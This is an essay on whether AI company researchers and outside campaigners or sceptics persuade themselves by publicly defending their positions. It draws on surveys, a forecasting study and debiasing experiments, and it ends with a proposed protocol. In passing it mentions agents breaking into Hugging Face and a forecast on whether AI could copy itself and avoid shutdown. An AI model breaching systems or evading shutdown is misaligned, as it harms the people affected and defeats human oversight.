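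The resignation was unusual because colleagues still at the company publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

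*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic answered Coxon publicly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Pachocki and Clark issued their warnings in the same month.

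Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video statements by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. The participants insisted their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also said AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, which is a mild social penalty of the kind Kuran describes.

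### What Coxon's colleagues agreed with

When Hubinger and Marks posted, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Bad publicity could have cost the company, and probably its employees, a lot of money, so the two men are unlikely to have exaggerated their fears to please their employer.

But much of what they said agrees with Anthropic's position. Anthropic has always said that AI could be catastrophic, and Reuters reported in September that the company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe. It does show that an Anthropic employee can talk about extinction without contradicting the company's public position.

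Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is harder to reconcile with a favourable view of the company. But the replies Nolan quotes do not repeat Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and neither man resigned. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and also that Anthropic should be the one to build it. If defending their employer has affected what Anthropic staff believe, it is more likely to have affected the second belief.

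Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is only weak evidence against self-persuasion. Senior people have usually had more years to defend the company, so self-persuasion would be expected to make them less concerned. But they also see more of the alarming evidence, and Anthropic's founders were worried before the company existed. It would be more useful to know whether senior staff are surer than junior staff that Anthropic's strategy is right, which Marks did not say.

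Coxon and his colleagues are evidence against the cruder claim that working at an AI company reliably removes people's doubts. After three years of training models, Coxon thought both of his employers were behaving recklessly. But his job was to do research, not to speak for Anthropic, so his case is little evidence about the effect of defending a company in public.

### Criticism of political spending

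Some OpenAI researchers criticised the company's leaders on a matter that had little to do with extinction. Curi reports that they openly attacked a pro-AI political group backed by OpenAI's president, Brockman, who then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation and pro-regulation candidates towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

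This is clearer dissent than the petition, because the critics opposed something a senior executive was doing at the time. It is less clear that they caused the change. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions, and people close to several AI companies said executives were also reacting to a political backlash and to safety incidents.

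Under Kuran's theory, these critics would be among the first to speak. The best researchers are scarce, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep them. When critics like these appear to win, colleagues may conclude that dissent is safe. They could have concluded the opposite when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff soon afterwards, whatever the reason.

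### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys show that worry about AI was common among researchers before 2026. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

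Opinion on how fast AI should advance may have changed more recently. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 35 percent wanted slower progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers* notes that those who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" by three to one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

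Neither figure shows what company staff think of their employers, since most AI researchers don't work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The survey of its own staff that Anthropic published in October 2026 covered AI's capabilities, not company policy. An employee who expects enormous progress by 2030 could either approve or disapprove of the company's part in it.

In a University College London survey that separated industry from academia, 25 percent of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academics sided with the public and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission. Industry staff therefore leaned slightly towards their employers' interest, though they may have done so before they took the job.

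The same survey also suggests that people at the leading companies are not typical of the field. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that existential risk was not the main AI concern of the more than 4,000 researchers surveyed in over 90 countries. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something they think is more likely.

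### Hidden doubts or new information

The open dissent of 2026 looks much like one of Kuran's cascades. A few prominent people gave warnings, then Coxon resigned, and within a day colleagues joined in. One signer of the petition, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that fits Kuran's account. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge here means that people learn what others think, and also learn that others have learned it.

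Other signers describe changing their minds. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that recent progress had been "a shock" even after three years of testing what AI models can do. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt viscerally, and later said that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, the incident and the speed of progress gave people new reasons to worry.

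The timing fits both explanations, because Kuran's theory also predicts that a shock will set off a cascade. If staff had hidden the same doubts for years, anonymous surveys should show a high and steady level of worry while public statements suddenly changed, but if they learned something new, their anonymous answers should have changed at about the same time as their public statements. The 2022 and 2023 surveys show that some worry already existed, and there are hints in the November 2026 survey that it has grown, so both explanations are probably partly right. But those surveys cover the whole field, and a test would require asking staff at the same companies the same anonymous questions before and after July 2026.

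Some statements that sounded like dissent agreed with the employer by the time people made them. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in mid-September both Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Altman called for a slower pace. After that, employees of either company took little risk in saying that AI was moving too fast.

### People who did not sign or answer

The AI companies employ many more people than signed the petition. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed with it, feared the consequences, doubted it would help, or never read it, so the signatures can't show what share of staff have doubts. Fear should matter most for people with little bargaining power, such as new recruits or staff whose visas depend on their jobs.

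Surveys have a similar problem, because few people respond. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2023 responded, compared with 4 percent for the London survey. AI Impacts took steps to reduce the resulting bias, but a low response rate leaves a lot of room for it. Suppose 15 percent of a company's staff answer a survey and 55 percent of those want to slow down. The share of all staff who want to slow down could then be anywhere from about 8 percent, if everyone who didn't answer disagrees, to about 93 percent, if they all agree.

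People who resign also drop out of staff surveys. If 30 of a company's 100 employees have doubts and ten of the doubters leave, the share of employees with doubts falls from 30 percent to 22 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of Anthropic's staff taken after 8 September would not include Coxon.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge that would make it less risky for the remaining doubters to go first. Researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but the pledge would take effect only if enough researchers across the leading companies made it too. If the organisers kept the names secret until then, a researcher could join without first becoming a lone critic. The number of pledges would still leave out people who have doubts about their employer but don't think stopping work is the answer.

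## Outside campaigners and sceptics on AI risk

Many of the debaters and students in the experiments drifted towards the side they had to argue, even though they had no employer to defend. People outside AI companies who have spent years on one side of the debate about AI risk may have done the same. Some, including campaigners, scientists and bloggers, warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others dismiss the danger. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that the computer scientist Yann LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

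Nobody appears to have measured self-persuasion in either group. The next table compares typical members of each with company spokespeople. Most of its entries are inferences from how these people earn a living and spend their time.

| | Company spokespeople | Campaigners and writers who warn | Sceptical researchers and commentators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Podcast hosts, legislators and colleagues | Supporters, donors, journalists and officials | Academic colleagues, readers and journalists |
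| Pay | High salary, often with equity | Nonprofit salary, grants, donations or subscriptions | Often a university salary, sometimes subscriptions or an industry job |
| Reputation | Rests on technical work and the employer's standing | Often rests on the warning itself | Usually rests on other work, sometimes on the scepticism |
| Repetition | Occasional for most, constant for a few executives | Constant for full-time campaigners | Frequent, often in reply to new warnings |
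| Cost of changing one's mind | Friction at work or a new job, often in the same field | Possible loss of job, allies and sense of purpose | Embarrassment, but rarely the loss of a job |

Full-time campaigners probably get the most practice at publicly defending a position, because it is their job. A researcher who gives twenty interviews a year still spends most of the working week on models.

Sceptics have mainly addressed the general public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the media sometimes cover their criticism extensively, but that hardly any scholarly publications develop it systematically. A columnist has little room for qualifications and no referee asking for them, so a sceptic who keeps repeating a view in columns could forget its qualifications as easily as a company spokesperson could. The same could happen to campaigners who rely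 on slogans.

Outsiders rarely own shares in an AI company, but their income can still depend on the views they defend. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, now works on safety through LawZero, a nonprofit whose backers include funders concerned with existential risk. The blogger Noah Smith and Dan Williams, who defends a moderate scepticism, both sell subscriptions. Donors and subscribers mostly pay for work they already like, which gives researchers and writers some reason not to disappoint them.

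### Eight weeks of argument between the two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people from the two camps in April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The report uses aliases, so readers cannot tell how many participants argue about AI in public.

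Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also debated on a private forum and looked for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start and the end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

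| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the way governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, which they would have seen anyway. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

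The two groups did not move apart, which is mild evidence against the idea that defending one's own view makes it much more extreme. But the participants had to state their opponents' case and name the evidence that would change their own minds, which campaigners and columnists seldom do. The project also had no comparison group that did not take part in the debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sides was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

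The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30 and 40 percent for AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

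The researchers leave open how much of the disagreement comes from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from "potentially non-epistemic factors" such as motivated reasoning. They also found that members of each group would learn a lot from hearing that their peers had changed their minds. They think this is more likely because people trust their peers to notice new information than because they defer to them. Either way, a campaigner or sceptic whose friends all share their view would have less reason to reconsider.

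Such small shifts also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes, as Rosenberg and colleagues do, that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they differ over cause and effect and over forecasts, rather than over morals. Advocacy seems to change minds most easily in this sort of dispute. Debaters who argued an assigned side shifted more clearly on facts and on the strength of the case than on which charity deserved money.

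### Forecasts checked in 2025 and 2026

No published follow-up appears to have asked the same 22 people for new estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has instead checked the earlier tournament, which had 169 participants in 2022. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. So neither group's overall record is yet a reason to trust it more than the other.

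The superforecasters were too cautious about AI in at least one case. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. But people who are right about how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out a plan to test, as questions about 2030 resolve, whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

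The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a separate panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how AI will affect society. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the institute collected updated answers to a question from summer 2025. A study of self-persuasion among campaigners and sceptics would need repeated answers like these and a record of who had argued in public in the meantime.

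### Outsiders who changed their minds in public

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology. He said he had "suddenly switched" his view of whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns. According to Fortune (2026), he worried mainly about bad actors and loss of human control in 2023, and by 2025 he was also arguing that AI would cause massive unemployment while profits soared. He could have added this argument because he kept looking for reasons to worry or because he kept learning.

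Bengio became alarmed in the same year and has described the change in more detail. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 were far more capable than he had expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and now put it at 5 to 20 years with 90 percent confidence. He found the change painful because it meant questioning the value of his own work. He also warned that people on both sides, himself included, could be biased.

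In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of LawZero's research on "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions without having goals of its own. He may have learned from the research that the idea works. But he also leads LawZero, which exists to develop it, and has had to explain its promise to funders and journalists, so self-persuasion could have added to his confidence. But he also told Goldman that the leading companies' belief in their own beneficence was a case of "motivated cognition", which he said he had experienced himself. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview from that April, he was still criticising how they develop AI, while his own critics argued that Scientist AI might arrive too late.

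Several bloggers have become more worried about AI risk. Smith argued in early 2023 that language models would not destroy humanity. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from early 2026, he says he had not foreseen AI agents that write and run their own code, and he now fears someone will use them to design and release deadly viruses. He adds that an earlier post had sounded gloomy partly because his rabbit was ill, so a change of tone does not always reflect a change of belief. Sarah Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, no longer stands by her April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", because she had seriously underrated the AI industry. She still doubts that current models have real goals.

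Fernando Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, gives a longer list of reasons for changing his mind. He had hoped making AI safe would be a normal engineering problem, but says newer training methods have made models harder to understand and more often misaligned. He also now thinks people will willingly hand control to AI. Before announcing this change, he wrote four essays on how AI could leave ordinary people without work or power. His account is consistent with writing them having been how he learned what he thought, but also with it having pushed him further than the evidence did.

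Some people also move in the other direction. *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is by a blogger who had announced that they were no longer a doomer. Hundreds of people replied, and their criticism changed the blogger's mind about one part of the argument and made them defend another part more strongly.

Many of these people say that events moved them when arguments had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author found a famous list of AI dangers convincing in 2022 but did not really feel the risk until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sceptics in the 2023 project had also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory.

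### Independence and identity

Outsiders have no employer to ask them for a defence and no communications team to edit out their doubts. If equity strengthens belief in a company's position, as the experiments on commissions weakly suggest, most outsiders avoid that influence. Bloggers can gain readers by announcing that they were wrong. These differences are a good reason to expect less pressure on what outsiders say, but a weaker reason to expect less self-persuasion, because students in the 39-laboratory replication shifted their attitudes just as far when they felt free to refuse as when someone told them to write.

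However, a campaigner's position may be their whole public role. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that at 77 he saw his mission as warning people about AI, not doing more research. A company researcher who loses faith in their employer can resign and remain a researcher, but someone who has written a book predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone, or built a following by mocking that idea, has much more to lose by changing their mind. Outsiders also can't see companies' internal tests, and they argue about events that may be decades away. Such uncertain questions are open to bias, since the forensic experts who thought they knew who had hired them were most biased on the scores that depended most on their judgement.

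A person's exposure to self-persuasion probably depends more on whether they have a role besides arguing about AI risk than on whether they work for an AI company. Smith and Borretti write about many subjects and could change their minds about this one without losing their audience. A professor with a permanent post is in a similar position. The most exposed are likely to be full-time campaigners, commentators known mainly for dismissing AI risk, and company executives who defend the same strategy every week.

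### Two biased sides and one answer

It is tempting to conclude that the two camps' biases cancel out, or that the whole disagreement is psychological. The size of the effect makes the second idea unlikely. Arguing one side in a debate moved people's factual beliefs by roughly 3.5 points out of 100. Suppose past advocacy had pushed the concerned group's initial median up by that much and the sceptics' down by the same amount. Without it, the medians would have been 21.5 and 3.6 percent:

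gap with advocacy = 25 − 0.1 = 24.9 points

gap without advocacy = 21.5 − 3.6 = 17.9 points

More than 70 percent of the disagreement would remain. Years of advocacy could have a larger effect than one debate, but nobody knows how much larger.

Explaining why someone holds a belief also does not show that the belief is false. In the mock lawsuit over the motorcycle accident, both sides made biased guesses about an award that the judge had already set. Whether AI turns out to be dangerous likewise does not depend on who enjoys arguing about it.

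Compromising between the two sides is no safer. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The gold-medal score came in 2025, so a compromise between the two forecasts would have been less accurate than the experts' forecast.

Campaigners' and sceptics' concessions to the other side are more informative than restatements of their own views, because self-persuasion does not easily explain concessions. Williams still doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but accepts that people who expect this are right about the direction of AI progress and that no argument for scepticism is decisive. Such concessions are still imperfect evidence, since a writer can make them to seem fair and win readers' trust.

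## Ways to limit the effect

The best-tested way to limit self-persuasion is to have people write down reasons why they might be wrong. Experiments also support making people accountable to someone whose opinion they don't know, and some evidence supports exposing them to real dissent. The evidence for measures borrowed from courts and other institutions, such as separating advocates from evaluators, is mostly indirect. Telling people to be fair does little. At the debating tournaments, neither payment for accuracy nor an hour of opposing argument removed the bias.

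### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two kinds of instruction in two experiments with 150 people in total. In one, described in *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017), people who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The experimenters told some of them to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

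People who had tried to be objective still thought the research supported their own side. Those who had imagined the opposite result did not favour the studies they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in the other experiment, which looked at how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

Like company spokespeople, these participants already had a firm view, but they were reading evidence and did not have to defend their view. The technique therefore seems most useful while a researcher is preparing to speak. For example, someone who plans to cite a test in which a model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests could ask whether they would have called the test unrealistic if the model had refused only 70 percent.

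### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues tried a similar approach with people who had a side to defend. In their 1997 experiment, 98 business students negotiated over the motorcycle accident in pairs. In half the pairs, both students listed the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. Only 4 percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others, and their average legal costs were about half as high.

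Stark and Milyavsky later gave their law students a version of the same case with all the sums of money 50 percent larger. The next table shows how much higher the plaintiff's side put each figure than the defendant's side did.

| Experiment | Judgement | Gap without a list | Gap with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | Judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
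| Stark and Milyavsky | Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The list seems to have made predictions less biased in both experiments, but neither measured the improvement precisely. In the first, the published standard errors imply that the list narrowed the gap by between about $2,500 and $32,000. In the second, a change as large as the one observed would occur about 7 percent of the time if the list had no effect.

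Listing weaknesses hardly affected what students thought was fair. A spokesperson who lists the weaknesses of a release decision might therefore better predict what will go wrong, yet be just as sure the company was right to take the risk.

Students in the first experiment also learned from the instructions that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', so some may have adjusted their answers to allow for that. This is less likely because telling negotiators about the bias had no effect in earlier work by the same researchers. Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive, which may partly explain their weaker results.

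*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 481 practising lawyers and asked some of them for reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a real case. The confidence of the lawyers who were asked matched their results no better than the other lawyers' did. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in an outcome may be harder to correct. This may apply to AI company staff, who have a great deal invested in their company's outcomes.

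Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that listing arguments against a suggested value made experts' estimates less dependent on it. Expertise alone therefore does not seem to prevent this technique from working, but those experts were not defending a client or an employer.

In *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, Jeklic (2023) tested several techniques on 166 people acting as legal advisers. The techniques included warning them about the bias, asking them to take the other side's perspective, and asking them to make a second estimate assuming their first was wrong. The techniques reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

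Breaking a judgement into parts may help more. According to Spamann, a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer eliminated the bias by having people estimate the separate probabilities in a calculation and then showing them the result. An AI researcher could do the same for a model that has passed a safety test. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that its safeguards are leaky, that leaky safeguards would pass the test half the time, and that robust ones would pass 90 percent of the time. The chance that the safeguards are leaky despite the pass is then

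(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

A researcher who had been telling interviewers that the test settled the matter might be surprised by a figure of 19 percent. The researcher could still choose convenient inputs, but a colleague can challenge each one separately. Schweizer's participants were not lawyers, and the question was not a legal one.

Stark and Milyavsky describe considering the opposite as a form of counterattitudinal advocacy. If people are persuaded by thinking up arguments, listing weaknesses in the employer's position uses the same process to persuade them against it. Asking for only two or three weaknesses might be wise, because longer lists can backfire, as in the experiment on helping others.

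The exercise would take perhaps an hour before each interview. The greater drawback for a company is the resulting document, in which its own researcher explains why a release may have been a mistake. A court could demand the document, or someone could leak it.

### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people that they would have to justify their opinions on political issues to someone else. Those who knew that person's politics tended to shift their stated opinions towards that person's views, while those who didn't know thought about the issues in a more complex way and gave more weight to arguments on both sides.

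In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already committed to an opinion looked for ways to defend it when they had to justify their views to others. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that this kind of accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge people's reasoning rather than their conclusions.

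An ordinary communications review meets few of these conditions. The researcher usually knows what the reviewers would like to hear and has often already agreed to defend the company. On this evidence, such a review could make the researcher more defensive.

A company could instead ask researchers to explain their assessment of a model to an outside specialist before deciding whether to release it. The specialist would need access to confidential results and have to keep their own opinion private. This would cost money and could delay a release. It would also be hard to sustain, since researchers would soon learn what a regular reviewer tends to think. The experiments measured how people thought about an issue in a single session, so they do not show that accountability prevents a gradual change of view over many interviews.

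### Real dissenters and appointed ones

A company can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a decision whatever they privately think. In experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups that included someone who sincerely disagreed came up with better and more original ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. In one of the experiments, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

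This may be because people feel less need to reconsider when they know their critic doesn't believe the criticism. They may also feel they have done their duty by listening. However, the experiments used small laboratory groups and mostly measured the ideas people produced, so they are limited evidence about lasting beliefs.

An appointed critic may still be useful, because the role could change the critic's own views. A spokesperson who had to argue against the next release in an internal meeting might become somewhat more open to the other side, as the students who argued for higher fees did. This would require few resources.

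Real dissent is harder for a company to maintain than dissent from appointed critics. The company has to hire and keep people who disagree with it, show them the evidence, and accept slower decisions and occasional public embarrassment. If doubters leave or expect punishment for speaking, the company may end up with only the appointed critics.

### Hiding who the client is

Forensic experts gave different scores depending on which side they thought had hired them. A court or an intermediary could send experts the case file without naming the client. This should remove the bias, since experts can't lean towards the side paying them if they don't know which side it is, but lawyers could still choose among experts.

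Hiding the client is harder in AI because a company's own staff know whose model they are testing, and outside evaluators can often recognise a model from its style. But a company could remove the names from test results for several models, including older ones and a competitor's, and ask outside reviewers which models have adequate safeguards. It would have to share confidential results and spend time disguising them. The reviewers would also lack context, such as how the company plans to monitor the model after release.

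### Separating defenders from evaluators

Students in Engel and Glöckner's study were still biased after they had stopped working for the prosecution or the defence. That is a reason not to let a researcher who publicly defended the last release judge the safety of the next model. Separating the jobs would reduce the bias's influence on the decision, though the spokesperson would remain just as biased.

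The evaluators would still hear the company's arguments from colleagues, and many would own equity. They might be less biased if they recorded their assessment before learning what managers wanted, like the students who judged the motorcycle case before learning their side. Spamann suggests testing whether lawyers who first read a case neutrally would keep a more balanced view after taking a side.

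An independent assessment also has to reach the people making the decision. Sadka (2018) reports a field experiment in Mexico's largest labour court in which giving both sides a prediction of the outcome doubled the settlement rate. This worked only when the worker was there to hear the prediction, not when the worker's lawyer attended alone. So at an AI company, the evaluators should report directly to the board or whoever approves releases, not through an executive who has been defending the company's plans.

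The main drawback of this separation is the loss of expertise. The person who best understands a model's safeguards is often also the best person to explain them in public, and a small team may not have two such people.

### Rotating spokespeople

Students who stated a view five times became more extreme than those who stated it once, which suggests that a company should share interviews among more people. But rotation could also spread the effect. Suppose a first defence shifts a researcher's view by 3 points and each later one adds 0.25. These totals use those invented figures for 20 interviews:

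one spokesperson: 3 + 19 × 0.25 = 7.75 points

ten spokespeople, two interviews each: 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 points per person

Rotating interviews among ten people more than halves the largest shift in opinion, but ten people's opinions shift instead of one person's. Rotation may be worthwhile if the single spokesperson would have been a senior decision-maker. If the spokesperson has no say over releases, the company might do better to leave all the interviews to them.

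Rotating spokespeople would also mean training more people and accepting less polished interviews. Journalists and legislators often want to hear from a particular executive, and others can't easily stand in for a chief executive.

### Private forecasts with dates

Before defending a release, a researcher could privately record how likely they think various problems are and what evidence would change their mind. The record would make a later change of view easier to notice, though it would not prevent self-persuasion. It would also guard against the memory bias seen in the audience-tuning experiments, because the researcher could check what they had originally thought.

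Forecasts can also help show whether a researcher's change of mind came from learning or self-persuasion. Suppose a researcher gives each of 100 possible problems a 20 percent chance before a series of interviews and a 10 percent chance afterwards. If about ten of the problems occur, the researcher probably learned something. If about 20 occur, the interviews may have made them too optimistic. One model release would rarely provide 100 separate questions, so a company would have to pool forecasts from many people and several models.

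The forecasts would take little time, but a company would need to let someone else hold them, because researchers are unlikely to record serious doubts if their manager can read them. As with lists of weaknesses, the company also risks having to hand over the forecasts in a lawsuit.

### Joe Carlsmith's safeguards

Joe Carlsmith's essay announcing his move to Anthropic describes several precautions an individual can take. He had published his views on AI risk for years, so readers can compare his later writing with the views he held before he joined the company. He also planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of opinions on AI.

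He had also agreed with Anthropic that the company would need to approve anything he wrote specifically about his work there, such as the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. He could otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He would keep the communications team informally updated about any AI-related writing he was planning. He said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

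He said he would not consider himself obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct or stated views, or to speak up whenever he disagreed. If people persuade themselves by producing arguments, declining to produce them on request is probably the most useful of these precautions. But the company loses a capable advocate, and other staff may have less power to negotiate such terms.

Some statements in his essay would make a later change in his views easy to see. He wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but was less sure of this than he would like. If he later wrote that Anthropic's plan was adequate, readers could see that his view had changed.

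Other statements are too broad to reveal much. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, which would still be true if his estimate fell from 40 percent to 12 percent. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked what conditions would justify that. Without specific conditions, a researcher can keep agreeing with the principle but decide each time that the moment has not come.

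Even if Carlsmith became clearly more favourable to Anthropic, a reader could not tell whether the cause was learning or self-persuasion, especially as there is no similar person who stayed outside the company to compare him with. He joined partly to learn how a leading AI company works from the inside, and he declined to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his colleagues' views. That is reasonable, since a promise never to be convinced would be a poor safeguard against bias.

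The essay also publicly defended his decision to join. It discusses the objections at length and says plainly that the decision may be a mistake, which should limit any effect on him. He still committed himself, under his own name, to the view that working there was worth trying.

### "Cached Selves"

In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk posted *Cached Selves*, a practical guide to this problem, on the forum LessWrong. They warned that because people want to be consistent, their past words and actions can shape their later beliefs, even when they said something casually or for an outside reason. They advised readers to be careful about what they say and to make it easier for themselves to change course.

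One suggestion is to treat past statements like money already spent, which should not affect the next decision. People could do this by imagining that they had just inherited their life from someone else. A spokesperson could ask what a newly hired replacement, who has no past interviews to stay consistent with, would think of the next release. This exercise is free and resembles considering the opposite, though nobody appears to have tested it on people who defend an employer.

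Another suggestion, from Salamon and Rayhawk, is to become more comfortable with lying, so that people would feel less need to believe their own false statements. This suits a spokesperson badly, because even if it worked, the public would be worse off with a spokesperson who lies knowingly than with one who is sincerely a little too confident.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal for an AI company or other research organisation. It combines the better-supported measures with a test of whether they are enough.

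1. Before managers announce a release decision, researchers who are willing to speak in public read the same file of test results. Each privately rates the case for release from 0 to 100, forecasts several checkable events and names evidence that would change their mind. A university or other outside body holds the answers.
2. If the company decides to release the model, the outside body draws half of these volunteers by lot to defend the decision. The others give no interviews about it but receive the same briefings.
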